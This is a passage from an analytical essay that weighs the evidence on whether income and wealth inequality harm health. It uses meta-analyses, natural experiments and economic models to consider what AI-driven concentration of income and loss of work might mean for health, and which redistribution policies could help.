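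About 925 in every 100,000 people in England die each year, so a relative risk of 1.02 would mean about 19 more deaths per 100,000 people each year. The figures for self-rated health are odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who rate their health as poor divided by the number who don't. If 21.6% of people rated their health as poor, a 6% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 22.6%.

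Many of the underlying studies are weak. Shimonovich and colleagues judged half of the studies of deaths to be at serious risk of bias, and 31 of the 38 studies of self-rated health to be at serious or critical risk. These studies usually adjusted too little for people's own circumstances, for example by accounting for education but not income. Leaving out the weaker studies hardly changed either estimate, which is somewhat reassuring. But the better studies could all have the same flaw, and with only seven of them left for deaths, the result was compatible with no effect.

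The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. The link between inequality and deaths was stronger in the United States than elsewhere, a pattern Lynch and colleagues had noticed 20 years earlier. They suspected this was because so many Americans had no health insurance. If so, inequality may do the most harm where people have to pay for their own care.

### Why two reviews reached opposite verdicts

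In a 2015 review, Pickett and Wilkinson concluded that income inequality probably causes worse health. Shimonovich and colleagues concluded in another review that the evidence can't support this. Both teams accept that there is a believable mechanism and that the inequality came before the illness.

They differ over how much these points prove, though both draw on considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether an association is causal. Pickett and Wilkinson count timing and biological plausibility as major support for their case. Shimonovich and colleagues treat them as tests that a true theory must pass but a false one could pass too. They give more weight to natural experiments and to associations that survive careful adjustment, but found both kinds of evidence missing or inconclusive.

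The reviews also disagree about how consistent the findings are. Pickett and Wilkinson point out that a large majority of studies find worse health in more unequal societies. That majority is weaker evidence if studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished, and for self-rated health, small studies with no significant result do seem to be missing from the literature.

The two reviews also looked at different evidence. Pickett and Wilkinson included comparisons of whole countries, while Shimonovich and colleagues accepted only studies with data on individuals. In the published plan for the later meta-analysis, *Assessing the causal relationship between income inequality and mortality and self-rated health*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2022) also complain that Pickett and Wilkinson did not search for studies systematically. *Going upstream*, a review of earlier reviews, found nine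 on income inequality and rated eight critically low in quality and the other low.

Pickett and Wilkinson blame most null results on short follow-up, the use of self-rated health, and measuring inequality over the wrong area. We can check these explanations against the 2024 data. Studies with longer follow-up did not find a clearly stronger link with deaths, although Kondo and colleagues had found one in 2009. The link with self-rated health was no weaker than the link with deaths, so using self-rated health doesn't seem to hide the harm. The complaint about area is harder to dismiss, because studies that compared regions found stronger associations than studies that compared cities or neighbourhoods. The eight studies that compared countries did not find stronger associations, but all eight used self-rated health. Shimonovich and colleagues found no multilevel study that compared deaths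 across countries.

This evidence better supports the more cautious verdict that nobody has shown a causal effect, though that is far from showing that there is no effect.

### What controlling for income removes

Pickett and Wilkinson's most important objection is that multilevel studies control for too much, which statisticians call over-adjustment. If inequality makes people ill partly by making them poor, a study that compares only people with the same income misses that part of the effect.

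In Deaton's equation, a wider spread of incomes lowers average health both directly (θ) and through the diminishing health returns to income (γ). Even if θ were zero, taking money from the poor and giving it to the rich would still shorten the average life. Multilevel studies estimate only θ, so a finding of "no effect of inequality" in one of them does not contradict this, though headlines often suggest it does.

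Controlling for income can also hide an effect of rank. Suppose people are harmed by how far their income falls below the local average, and two towns both average $50,000, but one is very equal and the other very unequal. A person with $20,000 is $30,000 below the average in both towns, so the theory predicts the same health in both. A multilevel study that controls for income would therefore find no effect of inequality, however harmful low rank is. Yet low rank would harm more people in the unequal town, because more people there have $20,000.

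The result changes if people compare themselves with those above them. Suppose one town has three residents, with incomes of $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000, and another has three with $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The middle resident has the same income and rank in both towns, but their shortfall on the Yitzhaki index is $10,000 in the first and about $3,300 in the second. A multilevel study could detect harm from that difference. Weak results from such studies therefore count against the claim that a wider gap above people makes them ill, and against Wilkinson and Pickett's claim that inequality makes life more stressful for nearly everyone. We can infer much less from them about whether being near the bottom is bad for health.

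Shimonovich and colleagues reply that income is a poor measure of social status, so holding it constant shouldn't remove all of the effect of status. That is fair, and it means the estimate could be too low by an unknown amount. It could also be too high, because a study that measures income badly, or in only one year, doesn't fully remove the effect of poverty, and some of that effect then looks like an effect of inequality. Both sides agree that researchers should not control for the steps between inequality and health, such as trust or a sense of control over one's life. Shimonovich and colleagues rated studies that did so as critically flawed.

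### Well-being and mental health

If inequality harms health through stress, it should affect mental health before it affects the arteries. In the largest test so far, published in *Nature* in November 2025, the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 multilevel studies of about 11.4 million people. The three earlier meta-analyses had covered 24, 12 and 9 studies. Sommet was "totally convinced" when he read Wilkinson and Pickett's *The Spirit Level* in 2014, according to LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), but he changed his mind after working with the data.

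People in more unequal places were no less satisfied with life or less happy than people in more equal ones. The abstract of Sommet and colleagues' meta-analysis, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, gives an odds ratio of 0.979 for each 0.05 rise in the Gini coefficient (confidence interval 0.951 to 1.008). An apparent harm to mental health disappeared once they corrected for the tendency of small studies with striking results to get published, leaving an odds ratio of 1.019 (0.990 to 1.049). They had also asked researchers in the field for unpublished results. When they reran the analysis in hundreds of different ways, about 95% of the versions agreed.

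The averages combine studies with different results. Inequality was linked to worse mental health in studies whose participants had low incomes. It was also linked to lower well-being where inflation was high and, oddly, to higher well-being where inflation was low. Sommet and colleagues found similar patterns in Gallup surveys of up to two million people, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026), they call inequality a "catalyst" that makes poverty and inflation worse but does no harm by itself. Sommet concludes that governments should focus on lifting people out of poverty.

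This counts heavily against the broad form of the rank view, in which inequality makes almost everyone anxious. It fits the resources view well, since the harm seems to occur where people have little. But Sommet and colleagues rated about 80% of the studies at high risk of bias, and combining studies doesn't remove their biases.

Rakesh, Shiba and colleagues, including Pickett, argued the opposite a few months earlier in *Economic Inequality and Mental Health* (2025). They cite a review of 42 papers in which 55% of studies linked inequality to worse mental health and only 12% to better mental health. Publication bias would distort exactly this kind of count, so the *Nature* study largely answers it. Rakesh and colleagues' argument that tiny effects add up across a population is harder to answer. In a country of 10 million people where 10% have depression, a relative risk of 1.01 would mean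 10,000 more cases. Sommet and colleagues describe their average estimates as smaller than the smallest effect worth caring about, but their confidence intervals don't rule out a 1% effect. No amount of survey data of this quality could distinguish a real effect of that size from a small bias.

Rakesh and colleagues also doubt that people in unequal places describe themselves accurately, because research suggests that they are more inclined to think themselves better than average and so might report being happier than they are. They also suggest that social media has made comparisons between places less informative. If teenagers in an equal county and an unequal one follow the same celebrities, they may feel equally inferior, and a comparison of the two counties would find no difference.

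An online experiment they describe gives this some support. Akihiro Nishi and colleagues randomly made some participants rich and others poor. The rich were happier than the poor only when people could see how much the others had. The game was short and involved little money, but none of the 168 studies could assign wealth at random as it did.

A newer meta-analysis, *Gender differences in the effects of economic inequality on mental conditions* (Kalinowski and Rössler, 2026), covered 21 studies from high-income countries that reported separate results for men and women. Like Sommet, it found no overall association between the Gini coefficient and mental health, but it did find signs of harm among women. Few of the studies measured the Gini coefficient, so Kalinowski and Rössler call this part of their work exploratory, and it needs confirming.

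Mental illness was much more strongly associated with a person's own income than with how unequal their country was. The odds were about 1.7 times as high in the lowest income group as in the highest. This comparison can't show whether people became ill because they had too little money or because they ranked low, or whether they earned less because they were already ill.

### Wealth inequality in American counties

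Nearly all of this research measures income, but AI might concentrate wealth even more than income. In a study of wealth inequality published in *JAMA Health Forum* in October 2026, Manuel Schechtl, Atheendar Venkataramani and their team followed nearly every US county from 1970 to 2020. As wealth became more unequal in a county's regional economy, death rates among its working-age adults were higher than they would otherwise have been. The average increase in inequality over the period was associated with about 12% higher mortality among women aged 25 to 44, according to Penn LDI's *Study Links Growing Wealth Inequality to Higher Death Rates* (2026). The link was strongest for suicide and drug deaths, and there was none for cancer.

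The study follows the same places over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as climate, can't easily explain the result. It also adjusts for poverty, income inequality, median income, median wealth, employment and education. Schechtl and Venkataramani regard cancer almost as a built-in check, because a county's current economy should have little effect on how many people die of cancer that year. If inequality had appeared to cause cancer deaths too, the method would probably have been flawed.

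That check can't rule out every other explanation. Opioid painkillers spread across the United States from the late 1990s, followed by fentanyl, and both hit some regions much harder than others. If wealth also became more concentrated in those regions, for instance because factories had closed, the study would find this same link to drug deaths but not to cancer deaths. Adjusting for employment and poverty only partly solves this problem.

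The more basic limitation is that the study compares places and has no data on any individual's wealth, so it has the same problem Gravelle identified in comparisons of countries. Two counties could have the same median wealth and the same poverty rate, but the poorest third of households might have $5,000 in savings in one and owe $20,000 in the other. The second county would be more unequal, and more people there might die after losing a job or falling ill, but the cause would be their own debts rather than other people's wealth. Penn LDI shows why savings matter by comparing two families that each earn $70,000, one with a house and a pension and the other with student loans and no savings. That example supports the resources view, with wealth in place of income.

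Schechtl and Venkataramani don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they list weaker public investment, high housing costs and chronic stress as possible explanations. Their study is a good reason to investigate wealth further. A similar study that recorded each person's own assets would be much more informative.

### Refugees sent to Swedish towns

People choose where to live, and healthy people may choose different places from unhealthy ones. In 1985 Sweden began assigning newly arrived refugees to towns across the country, which removed most of that choice. Grönqvist and colleagues used the policy as a natural experiment. Officials placed refugees wherever housing was available. They never met the refugees and knew only basic facts about them, such as age, education, family size and country of origin, which the researchers also had and could adjust for.

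They checked whether the placement was close to random by testing 48 possible links between refugees' characteristics and those of their towns. In the year of arrival, only four links were statistically significant, slightly more than chance would produce. Five years later, after the refugees had been free to move, 23 were significant.

The study followed 65,595 refugees who arrived between 1990 and 1994, when they were aged 25 to 60. About 28% spent time in hospital within five years. A rise of 0.031 in the town's Gini coefficient was associated with a 2.4% higher chance of a hospital stay, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than about 8%. Inequality was not significantly linked to heart disease, mental illness or any other diagnosis the study examined.

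This result is weaker evidence against an effect than it first appears. For a rise of 0.05, the size that the meta-analyses use, the estimate is an increase of about 4%, and the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a 12% rise. Hospital stays and deaths are different outcomes, but effects of the size in the meta-analyses would fit comfortably within that range. The study rules out very large harms like those researchers reported in the 1990s, but it can't be used to tell whether the modern estimates are right.

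The study is even less informative about deaths, because fewer than 1% of the refugees died. Shimonovich and colleagues count it as potentially important but inconclusive evidence against a causal effect on mortality. However, the figures in the original working paper are compatible with a 0.05 rise in inequality cutting deaths by more than half or raising them by about half.

The one sign of harm was among refugees who were at least 40 when they arrived. In that group, the same 0.031 rise went with about 9% more people going to hospital. It had no significant effect on their deaths or long-term sick leave, and when researchers test many groups, one will often show an effect by chance.

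Supporters of the rank view could also object that refugees are unusual, because they might compare themselves with other refugees or with people back home rather than with rich Swedes nearby. The study adjusted for each town's permanent characteristics, so it effectively compared people who arrived in the same town in different years. If inequality takes decades to damage trust or arteries, a change from one year to the next would do little. Sweden also provided the refugees with cheap healthcare and, at first, an income, which would have protected them from some of the harm that the power view predicts.

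Other natural experiments are rare. Incomes grew much more unequal in parts of Eastern Europe after communism, but many people lost their jobs and savings at the same time. Kondo and colleagues studied a milder case in Japan, comparing surveys from the late 1980s with surveys from around 2000, after a financial crisis and a period of growing inequality. The share of people in poor health had fallen in every occupational group. But clerical, sales and service workers had gained less than managers, and their odds of poor health rose from 1.02 to 1.14 times those of managers. So health can improve in every occupational group while inequality grows, although much else changed in Japan over those years.

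### Far beyond any inequality on record

These estimates are of little use for predicting deaths in a society where AI's owners receive nearly all the income, because small errors in them compound over a large rise in inequality. Suppose the Gini coefficient rose from 0.42 to 0.95, the extreme case that Trammell describes, which is 10.6 steps of 0.05. If the relative risk multiplied at each step, the 2024 estimate of 1.02 would imply 23% more deaths, because 1.02 to the power of 10.6 is 1.23. Its confidence interval would run from no change to a 52% increase. The 2009 estimate of 1.08 would imply that deaths more than doubled.

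We also have no good reason to expect every increase in inequality to do the same harm. Kondo and colleagues found stronger associations where the Gini coefficient was at least 0.3, and suggested that inequality becomes harmful only above some threshold. The newer meta-analysis did not find such a threshold, but only one of its 14 studies of deaths had a typical Gini coefficient above 0.40, so it could hardly have detected one at 0.5 or 0.6. The harm might also level off, because having a neighbour ten thousand times richer than you may be no more upsetting than having one a thousand times richer.

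Past increases in the Gini coefficient also reflected a mix of losses among the poor and gains at the top. On the resources view, only the losses make people ill, and the mix could be quite different with AI.

The power view is the hardest to judge from this research, because most of the studies of deaths compared cities or neighbourhoods within one country. If very rich donors persuaded the US Congress to weaken pollution rules or keep drug prices high, people in both equal and unequal American counties would suffer, and comparing the counties would show no difference.

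## What the evidence predicts for different AI futures

A forecast about health needs a forecast about incomes, prices and jobs, and economists disagree about what AI will do to all three.

### What economists expect

Much of the theory starts from a world in which machines can do anyone's job. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe it with one equation:

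*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

In this model, output comes from capital, such as buildings and equipment, and from labour, which can be human or machine. Machine workers are assumed to be perfect replacements for human ones. When they first arrive, wages fall because there is less equipment for each worker, and the owners of the equipment gain exactly what the human workers lose. But companies can build more equipment, and in the simplest version of the model they do so until there is as much per worker as before and wages recover.

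Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and their wages make up 60% of output. If machines then do the work of another 900 people and the amount of equipment also grows tenfold, output grows tenfold. The 100 people still earn $50,000 each, but their share of output is now 6%. So labour's share of output can collapse without making any worker poorer. But if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

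Future income inequality depends on who owns the machines. Trammell expects that full automation would raise the US Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth, if everyone held the same mix of assets. But the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house earns nothing extra from an AI boom. About 42% of Americans own no shares.

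*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a less extreme case than full automation, in which AI replaces only some workers. The wages of those it can replace, such as customer-service agents and routine coders, fall even as the economy grows. The wages of doctors, teachers and others it can't replace rise in line with output, and the wages of the engineers who build AI rise faster. Average wages could therefore rise while millions of people become poorer. The engineers do well only because, in this model, building AI takes human labour, which may not remain true.

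Other economists are more hopeful about wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which wages rise while the labour share falls, because output grows faster than wages. In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation there would reduce the share again but raise the average wage, though wages could fall in some industries.

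Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that change may be slow because the tasks that only people can do limit production. A computer can do a calculation in an instant, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. The largest gains can come only when AI can do nearly all of these tasks.

*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, argues that AI also needs workers because it learns from the data they produce. But this dependence could eventually hurt workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economy that can't do without human tasks does more of them, and AI learns to do them too from the additional data. Wages keep growing in the long run only if the economy can easily substitute one kind of task for another; otherwise they stagnate. Weak links may therefore delay the loss of work without preventing it.

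Most economists don't forecast dramatic change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions about the United States from 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they put the chance of rapid progress at 14%. In that scenario, AI by 2030 outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The table compares their main forecast for 2050 with their forecast if progress is rapid. The wealth figures for today and for the main forecast come from HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

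| United States | Today | 2050, main forecast | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP | – | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| GDP | – | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58% | 55% |

If wealth grows in step with GDP, the other nine-tenths of Americans would be no richer under rapid AI progress than in the main forecast. They would own a quarter of the wealth in the main forecast and a fifth in the larger economy under rapid progress. A quarter of 43.7 and a fifth of 54.7 are both about 10.9, so they would have about the same amount either way, roughly 60% more than today. The economists may not have meant this, because they answered each question separately. They also made these forecasts before much of this year's progress in AI, so 14% may already be too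 low.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. Changes that small would hardly show up in death rates.

### Jobs and wealth so far

It is still hard to tell whether AI has reduced employment. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes signs in American payroll data of slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Other research suggests that remote working, which makes beginners harder to train, may be the main cause. In Denmark, early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen too, but the companies that adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. Entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up. Ruan (2026), in *A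 New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites one study in which AI reduced employment in American local labour markets and another that linked AI to job growth in Europe before chatbots arrived.

AI might make pay more equal. When more than 5,000 customer-support agents got an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. In an experiment with nearly 1,200 adults, AI removed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. But beginners might not earn more for performing better, and employers could pay experts less.

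US income has been shifting from workers to owners. Pay and benefits fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of what seems to be 2025, according to figures from the columnist Greg Ip cited in Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. The decline began decades before the current boom, so AI can't have caused most of it.

### Four possible futures

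These forecasts differ too much to support a single prediction about health, so the table describes four futures and what each view predicts for health in them, compared with today. It leaves out better medicine, which could improve health in all four.

| Future | Resources view | Rank view | Power view | Work view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains, but the richest gain most | Better | Worse if distance from the top matters, unchanged if only position does | Better, unless the rich undermine public services | Unchanged while people keep their jobs |
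| Rents absorb what the poor gain | No better for the poor, and worse if rents outrun their incomes | Worse if distance matters | Worse | Unchanged while people keep their jobs |
| Income continues, but most paid work goes | Unchanged or better | Unclear, because workplace ranks disappear but the owners pull further ahead | Worse if governments neglect people whose work they don't need | Worse |
| The gains stay in a few countries | Better in those countries, little changed elsewhere | Worse elsewhere if people compare themselves with foreigners | Worse where foreign owners take the profits | Worse where export jobs disappear |

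### If everyone gains but the richest gain most

In the case where both halves of the population get richer, average life expectancy on the invented curve rises from 78 to 84 years, or to 86.7 with an even split.

But that curve treats the whole health gradient as an effect of income, and the cash studies suggest that income causes only a small part of it. The next table applies two upper limits on that part to the curve, a sixth from the Swedish lottery study and 24% from the OpenResearch trial.

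| Years of life added by each doubling of income | Average gain when both halves get richer | Further gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the invented curve) | 6.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.96 (OpenResearch upper limit) | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.67 (Swedish upper limit) | 1.0 year | 0.4 years |

If the weak cash results mean that unequal incomes do little harm to health, they also mean that higher incomes would do little good, at least in rich countries. Most of the improvement in health would then have to come from better medicine. But the upper limits these results place on the effect of income could be too low, because the Swedes already had free healthcare and the American payments lasted only three years.

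The main reason to expect worse health in this future is the distance version of the rank view, which has weak evidence behind it. Sommet and colleagues found no average effect of inequality on well-being or mental health, and the estimated effect on deaths is small and may be zero. The power view is harder to dismiss, but Sweden has had very unequal wealth for decades without losing its public services. People would probably be healthier than they are today, though not as healthy as they could be.

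### If rents absorb what the poor gain

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how workers could become worse off even if their wages don't fall. Rich owners take the homes near the centre of a city, so workers have to move to the edge and commute for longer.

Trammell doubts that ordinary housing would become scarce. "Quadrillionaires" might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they would have no use for a million family homes around Kansas City. The price of the median American house can already buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. All natural resources together earn only about 5% of the world's income. If people no longer had to live near a job, they could also move somewhere cheaper, although that would do little for someone who needs to stay near a hospital or an elderly parent.

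The owners of AI may collect more than landlords do. Economists also use "rent" for the extra profit that comes from controlling something others need, and Leigh compares AI's few suppliers to toll roads. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes that the owners of AI's intellectual property take about an eighth of output. If their power over prices grew, they might take a quarter, or nearly half in the extreme case. Even that would not necessarily make everyone else poorer. If output doubled and the owners took half, everyone else together would have as much as the whole economy produces now. Rents would leave the poor worse off only if they grew faster than output or fell mainly on the poor.

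If prices rose faster than poor people's incomes, there would be good reason to expect worse health among the poor. Sommet and colleagues found signs of harm from inequality where people had low incomes or inflation was high. American life expectancy also stalled in the 2010s while average incomes rose, though researchers haven't shown that housing or medical costs were responsible.

The size of the harm is much less certain. On the invented curve, a fall in income from $20,000 to $15,000 shortens life by 1.7 years. At the Swedish upper limit, it shortens life by about three months. But the Swedish figure comes from people who won money, and losing money may have a larger effect.

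### If income continues but most paid work goes

AI could eliminate jobs without lowering the wages of people who still work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats each job as a bundle of tasks, and the job survives as long as at least one core task needs a person. As AI takes over more tasks, the number of jobs shrinks and total pay falls, but the people who still have jobs may earn as much as before or more. Having a job could then become a mark of status, which would make being unemployed worse, unless the shame faded as unemployment became common.

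This future assumes that everyone else gets a full replacement income. Dutch men who lost their jobs were more likely to die despite generous benefits, though that result is fragile. Civil servants who chose to retire early were less likely to die. The evidence therefore suggests more deaths during the transition, especially if people lose their jobs suddenly, but it is much less clear about lasting harm.

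Korinek and Stiglitz also find retirement reassuring, since most people lead meaningful lives after they stop working. They think subsidised jobs would be better than cash alone if work does provide meaning that people can't find elsewhere. Ruan counts bargaining power among the things a society without jobs would have to replace. Clubs and voluntary work could provide structure and company, but they don't give people the power to strike. People living comfortably on government payments could lose them in a single budget, and their health would then depend on whether they could still vote the government out.

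### If the gains stay in a few countries

For decades, poor countries have grown by importing machines and methods that make their cheap labour more productive. Trammell expects this to stop once machines can replace that labour. After that, each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it started with. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites estimates that automation could remove up to 60% of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. AI also threatens the call centres and computer services that have brought income to India and the Philippines.

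Rich countries that import AI could fall behind too. In Wossnig's simulation of a country like Britain, companies pay licence fees to the foreign owners of AI, who gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, similarly exclude foreign owners' share of AI's earnings from their formula for residents' income. A country's output could therefore grow quickly while its people receive little of the gain.

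This future would waste the most potential to improve health, because extra income saves far more lives in poor countries than in rich ones. A single payment of about $1,000 in rural Kenya reduced infant deaths by 48%. Where 40 of every 1,000 babies die in their first year, the same reduction would save about 19. If each of them lived another 65 years, life expectancy would rise by 1.2 years. That exceeds the Swedish upper limit for a rich country whose average income more than triples. The Kenyan gain lasted only as long as the money did, so keeping it would require continued growth or payments.

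Medical advances may spread further than income gains. Many populations have become much healthier without growing much richer, and a vaccine designed with AI could protect children in a country that owns no AI. Care that depends on an internet connection would spread less easily. According to the Center for Global Development, only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and fixed broadband there costs 31% of average monthly income. Poor countries could therefore become healthier even as they fall further behind. The greatest damage would then be the deaths that economic growth would have prevented.

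### How large are the effects?

To compare inequality with job loss, it helps to turn changes in death rates into years of life. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age. In rich countries today, it doubles roughly every eight years. If death rates rise by a fraction *x* at every age, each person faces the risks of someone slightly older, and the loss is about

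years of life lost = 8 × log2(1 + *x*)

A 10% rise in death rates therefore shortens life by 1.1 years, and a 15% rise by 1.6. Sullivan and von Wachter similarly estimate that death rates 10–15% higher shorten the lives of laid-off workers in Pennsylvania by 1 to 1.5 years.

The next table applies this rule to the 2024 meta-analysis's estimates of how inequality affects deaths, and to Finkelstein and colleagues' estimates of the effects of job loss in trade shocks and recessions. The last row comes from the invented curve, for comparison.

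| Change | Effect on death rates | Effect on average lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient rises by 0.10, best estimate | +4% | −0.5 years |
| Gini coefficient rises by 0.10, confidence interval | 0 to +8% | 0 to −0.9 years |
| Employment falls by ten points, as in a trade shock | +15% | −1.6 years |
| Employment falls by ten points, as in a recession | −5% | +0.6 years |
| Both halves get richer, up to the Swedish limit | – | 0 to +1.0 year |

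The estimated effects of inequality on life expectancy span 0.9 years, while those of job loss span 2.2 years and include both gains and losses. Learning which kind of job loss AI resembles would therefore be more useful than measuring the effect of inequality more precisely. In their forecast for rapid progress, the economists attribute about half of the fall in the labour force to AI, or a little under four percentage points by 2050. Depending on the kind of job loss, that could shorten the average life by about seven months or lengthen it by about three.

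These figures are not forecasts. The trade shocks removed jobs from particular areas while most of the country kept working, and nobody knows whether a national loss of ten points would do ten times the harm of a loss of one. The rule also assumes that death rates change by the same percentage at every age, which they didn't after NAFTA. We also can't add the rows together, because people who lose their jobs usually lose income too, which makes incomes more unequal, so the same deaths could appear in more than one row. The job-loss figures come from places where most of the lost wages were not replaced, but a government made rich by AI could replace them.

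Better medicine could add more years of life than any of the losses in the table would take away. American life expectancy rose by about nine years between 1960 and 2010, partly because treatment improved and partly because people smoked less. If AI brought a third of that gain within a couple of decades, those three years would be almost twice the largest loss in the table. The average would rise much less if the new treatments reached only people with savings or good insurance. Access to treatment may therefore affect how long people live more than either inequality or job loss does directly.

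## What the evidence implies for sharing the gains from AI

If health depends on what people can obtain, a government should guarantee everyone a decent income, a home and free medical care, and it needn't worry about how rich the owners of AI become. If low rank makes people ill, the government should also narrow the gap between top and bottom. On the power view, it should protect public services and limit how much wealth anyone can accumulate or spend on politics. On the work view, it should make sure people have jobs, or other roles in which someone depends on them, even if they have plenty of money.

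A simple dividend shows how a policy can achieve one of these aims without another. Suppose again that ten owners in a country of 1,000 people have incomes of $10 million each and the other 990 people have $50,000 each. The government gives everyone another $50,000 a year. It could pay for this by taxing the owners or from the new earnings of a public fund, which would cost the owners nothing.

| | Before | Dividend from a public fund | Dividend from a tax on the owners |
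|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the 990 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Income of each owner | $10 million | $10.05 million | $5.05 million |
| Average shortfall of the 990 (Yitzhaki index) | $99,500 | $99,500 | $49,500 |

On the resources view, the two dividends are equally good. If distance from the top harms health, the first does nothing about that harm and the second halves it. If only position matters, neither helps, because nobody's position changes. Supporters of the power view would prefer the tax, but they would still worry about ten people having fifty times everyone else's income.

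### What the proposals pay

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) A basic income gives people cash but no control beyond their vote in elections. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares for the public and can vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves.

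| Proposal | What people get | Who pays | Main route to better health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic or "universal high" income | Regular cash | Taxpayers | Resources |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend or public services | Taxpayers who buy the shares, or companies that hand them over | Resources, and power if the public controls the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and the income from them | The same | Resources and power, and rank if it narrows the gaps |
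| Universal basic services | Free care, housing and food | Taxpayers | Resources and power |
| Job guarantee | A public job at a set wage | Taxpayers | Work and resources |
| Tax on wealth or compute | Whatever the government spends it on | Owners of wealth, or of AI chips | Rank and power |

A "universal high income" is a basic income in a much richer economy. Sharing a tenth of American output in 2050 among about 360 million people would give each person roughly $12,000 a year on the economists' main forecast, or $15,000 if AI progress is rapid. That would lift many people out of poverty, but few would call it a high income. Paying everyone $50,000 a year would take about a third of output even in the rapid case.

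Building a public fund would take time or a very large transfer of shares. Paying each of the roughly 340 million Americans $12,000 a year would take a fund of about $100 trillion at a 4% annual payout, more than all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth in 2025. A yearly dividend of $1,500, similar to Alaska's, would take about $13 trillion. Norway has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it saved oil money for decades and uses the income for public services.

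A fund could be built faster if large companies handed over some of their own shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan in which a public fund would collect these shares and give everyone an equal stake. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Someone with a large medical bill would probably be among the first to sell, so free healthcare would help protect shared ownership as well as health.

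Shared ownership is supposed to make payments harder to cancel. Trammell and Ho give an extreme example in which each citizen owns some machines and can switch them off, much as workers can strike today. They admit this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. They also accept that a basic income might last without such threats, as support for retired and disabled people has.

### Where the money would come from

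Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which would bring in less as labour's share of income fell. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on consumption to become more important first. Owners of AI would pay these taxes when they spent money, but would not be discouraged from investing. If AI systems eventually used much of the economy's output to build more AI, however, consumption would become a smaller share of the economy, and governments would have to tax capital directly.

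A "token tax" would apply to the use of AI models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. Growiec and colleagues expect its revenue to shrink relative to the economy. Companies can copy software almost for free, but they have to build chips and robots, so the owners of the hardware would end up with most of the income. A tax on compute, meaning AI chips and the machines around them, would therefore be a better long-term way to fund a dividend than a token tax.

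Governments could also limit how many chips and robots companies build, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds. The AI Futures Project proposes this in its *AI 2040* scenario. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax, since a company would have to buy them before building.

In principle, a tax on all capital income could give people the same incomes as shared ownership. The two differ politically because, under the tax, the owners would still control the capital and could move it abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than profits. Income from shares would rise automatically with profits. This gives supporters of the power view a good reason to prefer shared ownership, though nobody has tested whether it would protect health.

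Existing programmes would not automatically share the gains. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider what would happen if AI raised annual productivity growth in most of the American economy by half a percentage point. After 30 years, output would be about 16% higher than otherwise, and federal debt would be lower by 39% of a year's output, mostly because federal spending would grow more slowly than the economy.

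Social Security, for example, raises retirees' pensions in line with prices, not wages. Suppose a woman retires on $24,000 a year when the average income is $60,000. If average income then grows by 3% a year after inflation, her pension falls from 40% of the average to 22% over 20 years, although it buys as much as before. On the resources view, her health is safe unless the cost of rent or care rises much faster than the price index, whereas on the rank view she is worse off every year.

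### Two assessments that don't count health

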